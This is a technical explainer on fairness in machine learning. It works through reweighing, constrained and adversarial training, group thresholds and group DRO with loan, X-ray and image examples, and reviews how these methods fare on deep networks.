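The two sides would look for different evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues make a comparative claim, which can be tested by checking whether investigators with full records find discrimination they would have missed in human decisions, and whether algorithms treat groups better than the people they replace. Companies that destroy or withhold their records would undermine the claim in practice. Fazelpour and Lipton want evidence that the whole system brings lasting improvements in people's lives, such as borrowers escaping debt or students entering fields that had excluded them. A smaller gap between groups in test data would not persuade them. A live trial can provide both kinds of evidence, as Amsterdam's test of a welfare model did.

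Recent work tends to keep the formulas but claim less for them. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) repeats the objections about abstraction and measurement, yet still uses fairness metrics to evaluate corrections to early warning systems that outside vendors control. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) calls formal criteria precise, auditable and essential for complying with regulations, but insufficient because fairness is a human judgement. It proposes studying how people perceive an algorithm's fairness, which would show whether they accept a system, although people can accept an unjust one.

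*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) describes other critics' calls for "affirmative" algorithms that deliberately correct for unjust conditions. A bank could do this by lowering group B's threshold, but it would still need a formula, and it would have to judge how far to lower the threshold.

*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes testing whether data would still be good evidence in a world without structural injustice. It argues that the historical crime data behind predictive policing fail this test. In the loan example, postcode predicts repayment only because the groups live apart and group B repays less often. If injustice caused either fact, postcode fails the test, whereas a record of missed payments on an ordinary loan might pass. To apply the test, the bank would have to find out why group B repays less often,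 which its records do not show.

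## How is a fairness definition turned into a training method?

Once the bank has decided what its records measure and which gap between groups it ought to close, an engineer can act on that decision at three stages, described in *Fairness in machine learning* (de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues, 2026). Pre-processing changes the records before training, in-processing changes what the training minimises, and post-processing changes the decisions of the finished model.

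### Before training: reweighing the records

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, start from cases like an employment bureau whose records show that companies favoured white men for board jobs. The bureau wants a model to learn from these records without repeating the preference. One of their methods, reweighing, leaves every record unchanged but gives it a weight, which sets how much it counts in the average loss. The software documentation of Holistic AI gives the formula, which amounts to

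weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The numerator is the share of people who would have a given combination of group and label if the two were independent, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. In the loan data, half the applicants belong to group A and 45% of all applicants would repay, so under independence 22.5% of applicants would be group A members who would repay. The actual share is 30%, so these applicants each get a weight of 0.225/0.3 = 0.75.

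| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 300 | 0.75 | 225 |
| A, would default | 200 | 1.375 | 275 |
| B, would repay | 150 | 1.5 | 225 |
| B, would default | 350 | 0.786 | 275 |

After reweighing, each group still counts for 500 people, but the base rate is 45% in both. Group and label are now independent, so an applicant's group no longer helps to predict repayment. Postcode doesn't help either, because it predicted repayment only through group. The model that scored the north of the city at 57% and the south at 33% now gives everyone 45%.

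Reweighing can leave a large gap between the groups' approval rates when other inputs predict repayment within each group. Suppose that 400 people in A and 200 in B have steady jobs, and that 280 and 130 of them, respectively, would repay. Of the people without steady jobs, 20 in each group would repay. In the reweighed data, the chance of repayment is 65% with a steady job and 12% without one. The model therefore approves everyone with a steady job and no one else, which means 80% of A and 40% of B. It would have made the same decisions without the weights. In *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) call reweighting a surrogate because it constrains the training data but guarantees nothing about the model's decisions.

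Reweighing also removes the difference in base rates, which makes sense if prejudiced employers produced the labels. It can also make sense without prejudice. In an example from Kamiran and Calders, several researchers survey hospital patients, and the one who covers Eindhoven is quicker than the others to record anxiety. A model trained on the survey would overestimate anxiety in Eindhoven, and removing the link between region and label corrects this. But if 30% is the true repayment rate in group B, the weights make the data less accurate.

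Kamiran and Calders also tried "massaging", which changes some of the labels. They used a ranking model to pick borderline cases to change. In the loan data, relabelling 75 of A's repayers as defaulters and 75 of B's defaulters as repayers would bring both base rates to 45%. Massaging, and a version of resampling that duplicates or drops borderline records, reduced the gap most effectively, with little loss of accuracy.

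### During training: putting a price on the gap

In-processing puts the requirement on the model's decisions. For demographic parity, the engineer asks the computer to solve

minimise error(h), subject to |approval rate in group g − overall approval rate| ≤ ε for every group g

where h is the model and ε is the tolerance. This is a fairness constraint, a limit on the difference between groups that the training has to respect while it reduces error.

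*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) showed how to solve this problem with ordinary learning algorithms. The method handles criteria that compare averages over sets of people that are fixed before the model makes any decisions. This includes equalized odds, because who would repay doesn't depend on the model. It excludes predictive parity and calibration, because they concern the people whom the model approves or gives a certain score, and that set changes with the model.

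The first step is to combine the error and the constraints in a single formula, called the Lagrangian:

L(h, λ) = error(h) + Σ λₖ × (violationₖ(h) − ε)

Each constraint k has a multiplier λₖ, which is zero or positive and acts as a price on violating that constraint. Solving the original problem is equivalent to finding the balance point of a game. One player chooses the model to make L small, and the other chooses the multipliers to make L large. If the model breaks a constraint, the second player gains by raising that constraint's multiplier. If the model respects them all, the second player can do no better than set every multiplier to zero. The algorithm plays the game in rounds:

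1. The computer starts with multipliers that favour neither group.
2. It converts the multipliers into a cost for approving or refusing each person in the training data, and trains a model to minimise the total cost.
3. It measures how far this model violates each constraint and adjusts the multipliers accordingly.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until neither player could gain more than a small preset amount. It keeps all the models, and for each new applicant it picks one of them at random.

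Step 2 is ordinary training with weighted records, so the method works with any learning algorithm that accepts weights.

For demographic parity between two equally large groups, the multipliers reduce to one number, δ, which raises the penalty for approving members of A and lowers it for members of B. Suppose a wrong decision has a penalty of 1 and an applicant from A has a chance q of repaying. The expected penalty is 1 − q + δ for approving this applicant and q for refusing, so the model should approve if q is above (1 + δ)/2. With δ = 0.2, the threshold is 60% for group A and 40% for group B.

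This assumes that the model is given each applicant's group. If it isn't, the costs affect its decisions through proxies, such as where the applicant lives. In the north of the city, 90% of residents belong to A, so the average extra cost of approval there is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the threshold is 58%. In the south it is 42%. Members of B who live in the north therefore face nearly the same threshold as members of A, even though the constraint is meant to help their group. The women in male-dominated subfields whom Fazelpour and Lipton described were worse off for the same reason.

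The postcode model also shows why the final step picks models at random. The first model approves everyone in the north, which is 90% of A and 10% of B, and has an error rate of about 38%. Once δ passes 0.175, the model with the lowest penalised error refuses everybody, which makes the groups' approval rates equal but raises the error rate to 45%. If the tolerance is ten percentage points, the best solution is to use the first model for a random quarter of applicants and the second for the rest. This approves 22.5% of A and 2.5% of B, each ten points from the overall rate of 12.5%, with an error rate of about 43%. The constraint limits only the gap, so it permits a solution that refuses most applicants. A bank that also knew applicants' incomes would have better options.

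A developer who dislikes random decisions can train a separate model for each of many values of δ and keep the best one. This search runs along a line with two groups, but with four it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the game to models that choose among more than two outcomes. Its analysis also covers training that finds only a nearly optimal model in each round.

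### Why gradient descent needs a surrogate

Step 2 is to find the model with the fewest costly decisions, but gradient descent can't search for it directly. Suppose a small change in a parameter moves an applicant's score from 0.62 to 0.63. The bank approves the applicant either way, so neither the number of errors nor the approval rate changes. These quantities change only when a score crosses the threshold, so their slope is zero at nearly every setting of the parameters, which gives gradient descent no direction to move in.

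Engineers instead optimise a surrogate, a smooth quantity that stands in for the one they care about. Ordinary training already uses surrogates, such as the squared difference between score and label, or the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the score the model gives to the correct answer. For a borrower who repaid, any increase in the score lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is 0.51 at a score of 0.6 and 0.11 at a score of 0.9.

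Fairness measures need surrogates too. One is the covariance between a person's score and group, which de Bodt and colleagues describe as a relaxed proxy for demographic parity. With two groups, the covariance is zero exactly when their average scores are equal, but equal averages don't guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.6, while half of group B scores 0.3 and the other half 0.9. Both groups average 0.6, but a threshold of 0.5 approves all of A and only half of B.

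A closer surrogate replaces the jump at the threshold with a steep S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−k(score − 0.5))), and compares the groups' averages on that curve. In this example, it gives a gap of 18 percentage points with k = 10 and 49 points with k = 50, compared with a true gap of 50. But a steeper curve is flatter away from the threshold, so the gradient is almost zero for applicants whose scores are far from it. With any surrogate, developers have to check the gap in the actual decisions afterwards.

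The simplest way to use a surrogate is to fix one multiplier λ in advance and add λ × (surrogate gap) to the ordinary loss. This avoids the game, but the developer can't tell beforehand what gap a given λ will produce and has to train several models to find out.

### A second network that predicts the group

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, use a second model to detect information about the protected attribute in the first model's scores. The first model, the predictor, scores applicants as usual. The second, the adversary, learns to predict each applicant's group from that score. They train the two models together, adjusting the predictor so that its own predictions improve while the adversary's get worse.

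The adversary's inputs and training data determine which definition of fairness the training aims for. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the score. For equalized odds, it also receives the true label, so it can predict the group better than the label alone allows only if the score adds information about the group. For equal opportunity, it trains only on people who would repay. In each case, it receives the score rather than the final decision, because gradients can't pass through the threshold that turns a score into a decision.

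Let g be the gradient of the predictor's loss, h the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the predictor's parameters, and α a number that the developer sets. At each step, the predictor's parameters move in the direction opposite to

g − (the part of g that lies along h) − αh

Suppose there are two parameters, with g = (2, 1) and h = (1, 0). Ordinary training would move the parameters along (−2, −1). This would also lower the adversary's loss, making the group easier to predict. Removing the part of g along h leaves (0, 1). With α = 0.2, subtracting αh gives (−0.2, 1), so the parameters move along (0.2, −1). This step still improves the predictor and makes the adversary slightly worse.

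In a simulated example, the predictor has two inputs. The first, r, is the person's group, coded 0 or 1. The second, u, is a noisy measurement that averages one unit higher in group 1. After ordinary training, the predictor's score depended on 0.7u + 0.7r. After adversarial training for demographic parity, it depended on 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r cancels the group difference in u, which would still have affected the score if r had been deleted.

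If even the best possible adversary can't predict group better than by guessing from the groups' sizes, the scores contain no information about group. A weak adversary can fail even when the scores do contain that information. In the example where everyone in A scores 0.6 and B is split between 0.3 and 0.9, the score identifies the group perfectly, but an adversary that can only fit a straight line would do no better than guessing.

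Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Adult income dataset, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000. They aimed for equalized odds between women and men.

| | Women, ordinary | Women, adversarial | Men, ordinary | Men, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining differences were small enough to be due to chance. But the false negative rates converged almost entirely because the model missed more high-earning men. It identified 222 fewer of them than before, and only two more high-earning women (327 of the 590 in the test data, up from 325).

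Even with a simple logistic regression as the predictor, training in this test tended to settle near demographic parity instead of equalized odds. Gradually raising α helped. Zhang and colleagues call the method "hard to get right and often touchy", and their theory assumes mathematical conditions that neural networks usually do not meet. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) also reports that adversarial methods removed only part of the bias and were often unstable. It proposes using several adversaries, trained to examine different aspects of the model's internal data.

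### Training against altered photographs

The smile detector from Qin's talk used a different kind of adversarial training, in which the opponent is a search for misleading photographs. Gowal and colleagues call the method AdvMix. It minimises

average over photographs of [the largest loss that any permitted alteration of the photograph can cause]

Deciding which alterations to permit is where the specification enters. The method works in four steps:

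1. It uses StyleGAN, a network that generates pictures of faces from lists of numbers. Coarse numbers control features such as pose, and fine numbers mainly control colours. The researchers assume that the fine numbers never affect whether a person is smiling.
2. For each training photograph, the computer searches for numbers that reproduce it.
3. It keeps the coarse numbers and replaces the fine ones with those of a random face. It then adjusts the fine numbers in small steps that increase the smile detector's loss, using cross-entropy as a surrogate for the number of errors. It does this from five random starting points.
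4. The detector trains on the resulting picture with the original label.

The search matters most when some variations are rare. In an experiment with coloured digits, the researchers trained the image generator on data that were 99.9% red. A simple classifier trained on random colour changes from this generator classified about 54% of test digits correctly. With AdvMix, it classified about 85% correctly, because the search found the blue and green versions that random sampling almost always missed. When all colours were equally common, random changes worked slightly better than AdvMix.

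The researchers also searched for an alteration of each test photograph that would make the smile detector wrong. After ordinary training, the search found no such alteration for 19% of photographs. Training on random alterations raised this share to 24%, and AdvMix raised it to 75%. This test favours AdvMix because it uses the same generator and the same kind of search as AdvMix training.

Qin's talk is the only source for the fall in the skin-tone accuracy gap from 33% to 3.8%, and it names no dataset or publication for that result. The AdvMix paper gives only indirect evidence that skin tone affected the ordinary detector. In a handful of generated examples, brighter skin and rosy cheeks tended to make the detector classify a face as smiling. The authors suggest that these pictures look like flash photographs, in which people smile more often. If so, the detector had learned a shortcut,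 but a few examples can't show how large an accuracy gap it caused. The fine numbers also change make-up and lighting, so AdvMix did not isolate skin tone.

AdvMix trains a model to give the same answer for a face and for an altered version of it. This resembles counterfactual fairness, with an image generator in place of a causal graph, and doesn't directly target any of the four group criteria. If the generator changes something relevant along with skin tone, such as the shape of the mouth, the model learns to ignore that feature too.

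### After training: a threshold for each group

A bank may have bought its model from a company that won't retrain it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* shows how to achieve equalized odds by changing only the decisions. Each group can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis. The bank's original model puts group A at (30%, 80%) and group B at (10%, 60%). Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point.

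The bank can move a group's point by overruling some of the model's decisions at random. Refusing a share of the people the model approved moves the point in a straight line towards (0%, 0%), where nobody gets a loan. Approving a share of the people it refused moves the point towards (100%, 100%). By combining these changes, the bank can reach any point in a four-sided region whose corners are those two points, the group's original point and the point for a model that reverses every decision. The bank can satisfy equalized odds at any point where the two groups' regions overlap, and it can find the lowest-cost point in the overlap by solving a linear program.

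In the loan example, the best point is where the upper edges of the regions cross, at a false positive rate of 25% and a true positive rate of 66.7%. The bank reaches this point by refusing one in six of the people in group A whom the model approved and approving one in six of the people in group B whom the model refused.

| | Original | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy people approved in A | 240 of 300 | 200 of 300 |
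| Creditworthy people approved in B | 90 of 150 | 100 of 150 |
| Defaulters approved in A | 60 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
| Defaulters approved in B | 35 of 350 | 87.5 of 350 |
| Overall error rate | 21.5% | 28.75% |

(The half person is an average over the random choices.) Ten more creditworthy people in B get loans, but so do about 52 more who will default, and 40 creditworthy people in A lose theirs.

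Scores give the bank more options than yes-or-no decisions. Each threshold gives a pair of error rates, and each group's pairs form its ROC curve. If two groups' curves cross, the bank can achieve equalized odds with one threshold per group, set at the crossing. Otherwise, as *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) explains, at least one group needs two thresholds. In that group, the bank approves everyone above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one and decides at random in between, so two applicants with identical scores can get different answers. Equal opportunity needs no random decisions, because only the true positive rates have to match.

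A point that both groups can reach must lie under both curves. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) therefore finds that the adjusted model performs no better for any group than the original did for its weakest group, and often worse. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* presents this loss of performance partly as an advantage, because a lender that predicts poorly for one group must accept poor performance on everybody, which gives it a reason to collect better data on that group. In the loan example, though, some of the harm falls on the 40 people in A, who have no control over what data the bank collects.

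Whether thresholds lose more accuracy than necessary depends on the original score. The same paper proves that if the score is the best possible prediction from the inputs and group, adjusting it afterwards gives the best possible model that satisfies equalized odds. Real scores are not this good, so training with the constraint can do better. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) keeps the original score but works with the pairs of error rates each group can reach, instead of searching through thresholds.

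### What each method needs to know

The methods need different information at different times, which often decides the choice.

| Method | Group recorded in training data? | Group known for each new applicant? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Yes | No | A learning algorithm that accepts weights |
| Constrained training as a game | Yes | No | Repeated retraining |
| Adversarial debiasing | Yes | No, though the predictor usually uses it | A model trained by gradient descent |
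| AdvMix | No | No | An image generator, and a list of changes that should not matter |
| Group thresholds | Not for the original model, but needed with outcomes in a later sample | Yes | Scores or decisions from a finished model |

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires the least cooperation from the model's developer. But the bank has to use each applicant's group when it decides, which American lending law forbids. The other methods can avoid using the group at decision time, but most of them need the protected attribute in the training data, which many institutions don't record. In 2018, Agarwal and colleagues described achieving fairness without that attribute as an open problem. AdvMix avoids the need for it, but only for features that a generator can alter.

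The methods also differ in how much they reduce the gap. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues on four datasets, group thresholds nearly eliminated it but sometimes caused more errors than constrained training, while reweighing often left a substantial gap. These tests used logistic regression and decision trees, which are much simpler than deep networks.

### Choosing the trade-off after training

Constrained training builds the tolerance into the model, which is a problem if the rules change. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, give the example of a company that deploys a language model and learns months later that new guidelines require a smaller gap. Retraining could be too expensive. Group thresholds are easy to move, but they often sacrifice more accuracy. Sakata and Fukuchi's method trains the model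 so that moving the thresholds later sacrifices less accuracy.

For demographic parity, the most accurate thresholds on the chance of repayment have the form

- group A: 1/2 + t/(2 × A's share of applicants)
- group B: 1/2 − t/(2 × B's share of applicants)

With equal groups and t = 0.1, the thresholds are 60% and 40%, the same as the game produces with δ = 0.2. Raising t narrows the gap between the groups' approval rates until they match. For any tolerated gap, a computer can find the smallest sufficient t by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, without retraining.

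Each decision that the thresholds change becomes more likely to be a mistake. Refusing someone with a 55% chance of repaying instead of approving them raises the chance of a mistake from 45% to 55%, an increase of 0.1. For someone with a 90% chance, the increase is 0.8. In general it is |2q − 1|, where q is the chance of repayment. When the company relaxes the tolerance, the thresholds move back towards one half, and the first decisions to change back are those about people just beside the strictest thresholds. These are also the decisions where the change had raised the chance of a mistake most. Accuracy therefore recovers fastest when many people lie close to the strictest thresholds.

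Sakata and Fukuchi use this result as a training goal. Their network learns a new representation of the inputs, with a penalty on each person's distance from the boundary of the fairest classifier. The boundary moves as the representation changes, so training requires solving one optimisation problem inside another. They report better trade-offs than with ordinary threshold adjustment, and comparable or better ones than with constrained training. The model still needs each person's group when it makes a decision.

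Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, restrict what the last layer of a network can use. The earlier layers turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers from which the last layer makes its prediction. FairSplit divides this list into a "Fair Space", which the last layer receives, and a "Sensitive Space", which it does not. During training, one term of the loss reduces the statistical dependence between the Fair Space and the protected attribute. Another increases that dependence in the Sensitive Space, so the network can store information about the attribute there without using it in the prediction.

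The division itself depends on how much each number varies. Suppose the task is to detect smiles and the protected attribute is sex. For each number in the embedding, the computer calculates Vy, its variation among people with the same label, and Vs, its variation among people of the same sex. The number goes into the Fair Space if

Vs / (Vy + Vs) > 0.5

If Vy is 2 and Vs is 6, the ratio is 0.75. The number is nearly constant among people who are smiling but varies a lot among women, so it is more informative about smiling than about sex, and the last layer may use it. If the values are reversed, the ratio is 0.25 and the number goes into the Sensitive Space. The computer recalculates the split throughout training, so nobody has to decide in advance how large each part should be.

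Shkabrii and colleagues prove a limit on the remaining gap between groups, for any number of groups and outcomes. The limit shrinks as the Fair Space gets smaller and less dependent on the protected attribute. But it applies to the groups' average raw outputs before the network picks an answer, so, as with the covariance, the final decisions can still differ. The limit is also weak for small groups, because it contains a factor that can reach √2 divided by the smallest group's share of the population, which is about 2.8 for two equal groups and 141 if one group makes up 1%.

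## Do fairness-aware methods work on deep networks?

Researchers first tested many of these methods on logistic regression and other small models, which cannot fit every training record. An overparameterised network can fit them all, so a fairness constraint finds no gap in error rates between groups in the training data, even if there is one on new data.

### Why the constraint switches off

Suppose the bank trains such a network on its 1,000 applicants, with a penalty on differences between the groups' true and false positive rates. After enough steps, the network approves all 450 people who would repay and refuses the other 550. The true positive rate is 100% in both groups and the false positive rate is zero, so the penalty is zero and no longer affects the parameters. On new applicants, the network might approve 85% of the creditworthy people in group A and 65% in group B, but the bank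 could not detect this gap from the training data.

Demographic parity is an exception because it doesn't depend on errors. A network that has memorised the training decisions still approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so a penalty on that difference stays positive.

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues looked for this failure in a network that detects five conditions in chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. The table shows the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

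| Training method | Gap on training data | Gap on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.002 | 0.047 |
| Penalty on the difference in loss | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| Penalty for equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.087 |
| Penalty for demographic parity | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Minimising the loss of the worse-off group | 0.052 | 0.049 |

Ordinary training already made the gap almost zero on the training data, so the penalties had little to correct. The researchers then applied the three penalties to held-out images instead. The test gaps were 0.062, 0.091 and 0.054, all larger than with ordinary training. They concluded that the network had overfitted the penalty too.

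Only the penalty on the difference in loss clearly narrowed the test gap. The gap between men and women fell most for consolidation (fluid filling part of the lung), from 0.088 to 0.016. But the differences between age groups grew. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that a large network's decision boundary is so flexible that moving it to help one group easily harms another group that nobody is checking.

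The sizes of these test gaps are uncertain because the test set had only 234 images. On about 45,000 other images that the network had not trained on, every method in the table had a gap of 0.011 or less. The X-ray results are therefore better evidence that the penalties failed to help than that they did harm.

An experiment on face recognition gave a clearer result. The ordinary network identified 94.9% of men's photographs and 90.7% of women's, although women made up 56% of the people in the data. Face recognition networks like this one learn to keep different people's photographs a certain distance apart, and the researchers required a larger distance for women. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 percentage points to 1.4 on new photographs of people from the training data, but rose from 4.2 points to 8.1 on photographs of people who were not in that data.

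### Preventing a perfect fit

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, studied how the failure depends on a network's size. They tested MinDiff, a method in Google's TensorFlow software that aims for equal opportunity by adding a penalty when the scores of people with the positive label are distributed differently in the two groups. The networks had to detect blond hair in CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Only 6% of the blond people in it are men, and ordinary networks miss a far larger share of blond men than of blond women.

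In a small network that could not fit all its training data, MinDiff reduced the difference in false negative rates from 48.8 points to 37.1. In the largest network, it reduced the difference only from 42.5 points to 41.6. Large networks reached zero loss on the training data after about 20,000 of the 48,000 training steps, after which MinDiff had no further effect.

The researchers therefore added regularisation, which means any technique that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. One option is to stop training early, and another is to penalise large parameters. A third, called flooding, replaces the ordinary loss L with

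|L − b| + b

where b is a small number such as 0.1. If L falls to 0.04, the new loss is 0.16, and the only way to reduce it is to let L rise again. The loss therefore hovers around b, and the fairness penalty continues to matter.

Veldanda and colleagues compared the results by setting a separate threshold for each group so that false negative rates differed by at most ten percentage points. With these thresholds, the largest network's error was 5.8% after ordinary training and 6.1% with MinDiff. Adding early stopping or flooding to MinDiff cut the error to 4.7%, lower than that of any small network. Flooding did little on a second dataset, where early stopping and penalties on large parameters worked best, so developers have to try several kinds of regularisation.

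### Surrogates that miss the real gap

A model can also satisfy a penalty without memorising anything if the surrogate is too loose. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) examined surrogates that, like the covariance, compare the groups' average scores and ignore the threshold. In the earlier example where both groups average 0.6, the surrogate is zero whether the threshold is 0.2, which approves everybody, or 0.7, which approves half of B and none of A.

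Flexible models make this worse because they can change a few scores a lot. Suppose the network's raw outputs can be any number, and the average for the 500 people in group B is 0.1 below the average for group A. Raising the outputs of ten people in B by 5 each closes the gap. If the bank was already approving those ten people, no decision changes.

Lohaus and colleagues tested models that classify people by their similarity to stored examples, and found on the Adult income data that tightening the fairness constraint had almost no effect on the gap in favourable decisions unless regularisation kept the model simple. Their alternative, SearchFair, measures the gap in the actual decisions and searches for the penalty strength that brings it to zero. Its guarantee requires a training problem with a single best solution, which deep networks don't have. Even a reliable search can produce a useless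 model. On Adult, every method that achieved demographic parity did so by giving nearly everyone the same prediction.

Fairness constraints limit the gap better when their surrogates, the smooth functions that stand in for the jump at the threshold, approximate that jump more closely. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) compares two surrogates. A smoothed step almost met the chosen limit on the gap, while an ordinary S-shaped curve missed it by a wide margin. Rescaling the surrogates brought the actual gap much closer to the limit.

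### Networks that infer the protected attribute

Penalties for demographic parity can work on deep networks because they still apply when the network fits its training data perfectly. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* that these penalties often work by making the network treat groups differently, even though its inputs don't include group membership.

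The researchers chose nine traits from CelebA, such as smiling, youth and sex. They paired the traits in all 72 possible ways, with one as the trait to predict and the other as the protected attribute, and trained networks on each pair with 12 different penalty strengths. They then tried to predict the protected attribute from the numbers that reach each network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 cases, a stronger penalty tended to make this easier. In networks trained to predict whether people had been labelled "attractive", the strongest penalties let the researchers identify sex with 98% accuracy.

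To find out whether the networks used this information, the team built an openly group-aware model. It has one output f for the task and another output g for the protected attribute, and it decides using

f + a₁g + a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are numbers chosen to reduce the gap. This amounts to shifting the threshold according to a person's apparent group. With suitable values, the model reproduced the decisions of the penalised networks about as well as a second penalised network trained from a different random start. The researchers then replaced each person's g with a typical value for the other group. For the networks with the smallest gaps, up to 30% of decisions changed, compared with about 7% when a network was simply retrained. When a penalty had reduced the gap only slightly, as for smiling, few decisions changed.

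This behaviour follows from the training objective, because the most accurate way to achieve demographic parity is to use a different threshold for each group. It creates a legal problem in the United States, where the law bars employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex. Lohaus and colleagues argue that inferring the group instead of recording it makes no difference, so these networks are probably unlawful in many settings. They don't extend this finding to adversarial methods, which try to remove information about the group from the network.

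The group-aware model was also more reliable. When the researchers required the gap to shrink by 80%, it succeeded for all eight prediction tasks, while relabelling borderline training records succeeded for four and the penalty succeeded for one.

### Training for the worst-off group

Instead of penalising a gap, a developer can minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed this approach for deep networks under the name group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). It minimises

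the largest, over all groups g, of [the average loss in group g]

Their best-known test is Waterbirds, a set of artificial photographs for training networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The researchers pasted birds onto backgrounds of land or water, with about 95% of the training birds on the matching background. The training data contain 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A network can do well on average by using the background, a shortcut like those that cause social bias.

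Group DRO gives each group a weight, starting with equal weights, and repeats three steps:

1. The computer picks a group at random, takes an example from it and calculates the loss.
2. It multiplies that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small number, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It takes a gradient descent step to reduce the loss on that example, with a size proportional to the group's weight.

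With four groups weighted at 25% each and η = 0.1, a loss of 2 raises a group's weight to 28.9%. Groups with large losses gain weight quickly, so training concentrates on them.

This method also fails when the network fits the training data perfectly, because the loss is then almost zero in every group. The table shows accuracy on the Waterbirds test data. Worst-group accuracy is the network's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

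| Settings | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation made ordinary training less accurate on the smallest groups, but group DRO needed it to work well. A network that can't fit every record can keep its average loss low by making more errors on the rare ones. Group DRO counters this by minimising the loss of the worst-performing group. For hair colour in CelebA, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group with standard settings. With a strong penalty on large parameters, worst-group accuracy fell to 37.8% for ordinary training and rose to 86.7% for group DRO. The penalty had to be 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual strength.

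Even with the strong penalty, the model overfit small groups more than large ones. Its accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. This term is about eight times as large for a group of 56 birds as for one of 3,498.

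### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise birds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network in the ordinary way on their own version of Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the normal test and 93.7% when the same kinds of birds appeared on a plain grey background. Another network, trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds, scored 38.4% on the normal test and 94% on the grey one. The earlier layers had therefore learned what the birds looked like, but the last layer gave the background too much weight.

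To fix this, they keep the earlier layers and train a new last layer on a small held-out set in which every group is equally common. On standard tests of shortcuts like this one, the method matched or beat the best alternatives of the time with a small fraction of the computation.

The last layer is also much harder to overfit. In ResNet-18, a common image network, it has about 1,000 of the 11 million parameters when there are two possible answers. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, used this to answer Cherepanova and colleagues' challenge. They trained the network as usual, then trained a new last layer on balanced data with a fairness penalty. In tests on CelebA hair colour, this narrowed the gaps more than applying the penalty to the whole network, and the improvement carried over better to new photographs.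 The method was somewhat less accurate than retraining the last layer without the penalty.

### Levelling down

The gap between groups can also shrink because a model gets worse for everybody. In one experiment, Cherepanova and colleagues trained a face recognition network with an adversary that pushed it to remove information about sex. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 4.6 percentage points to 1.8, but accuracy also fell, from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women, whom the method was supposed to help.

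Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell criticised this pattern, known as levelling down, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argued that it follows from defining fairness as a small gap between groups, which treats harming one group as equivalent to helping another. No patient benefits if a model misses more cancers in one group so that its results match those in another. They proposed minimum standards that every group must meet. For example, a bank could require its model to approve at least 80% of creditworthy people in each group. The original model already does so for group A, so the bank would have to raise B's rate from 60% to at least 80% and would have no reason to lower A's.

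A related proposal is the no-harm test, which compares a model with one from ordinary training and requires that

error of the new model in group g ≤ error of the ordinary model in group g, for every group g

The test suits diagnosis, where a correct answer for one patient takes nothing from another. It works less well for allocating scarce places, because giving more to one group leaves fewer for the rest. It also depends on the labels being sound. If the labels came from prejudiced loan officers, a model that stops copying their decisions will appear to do harm.

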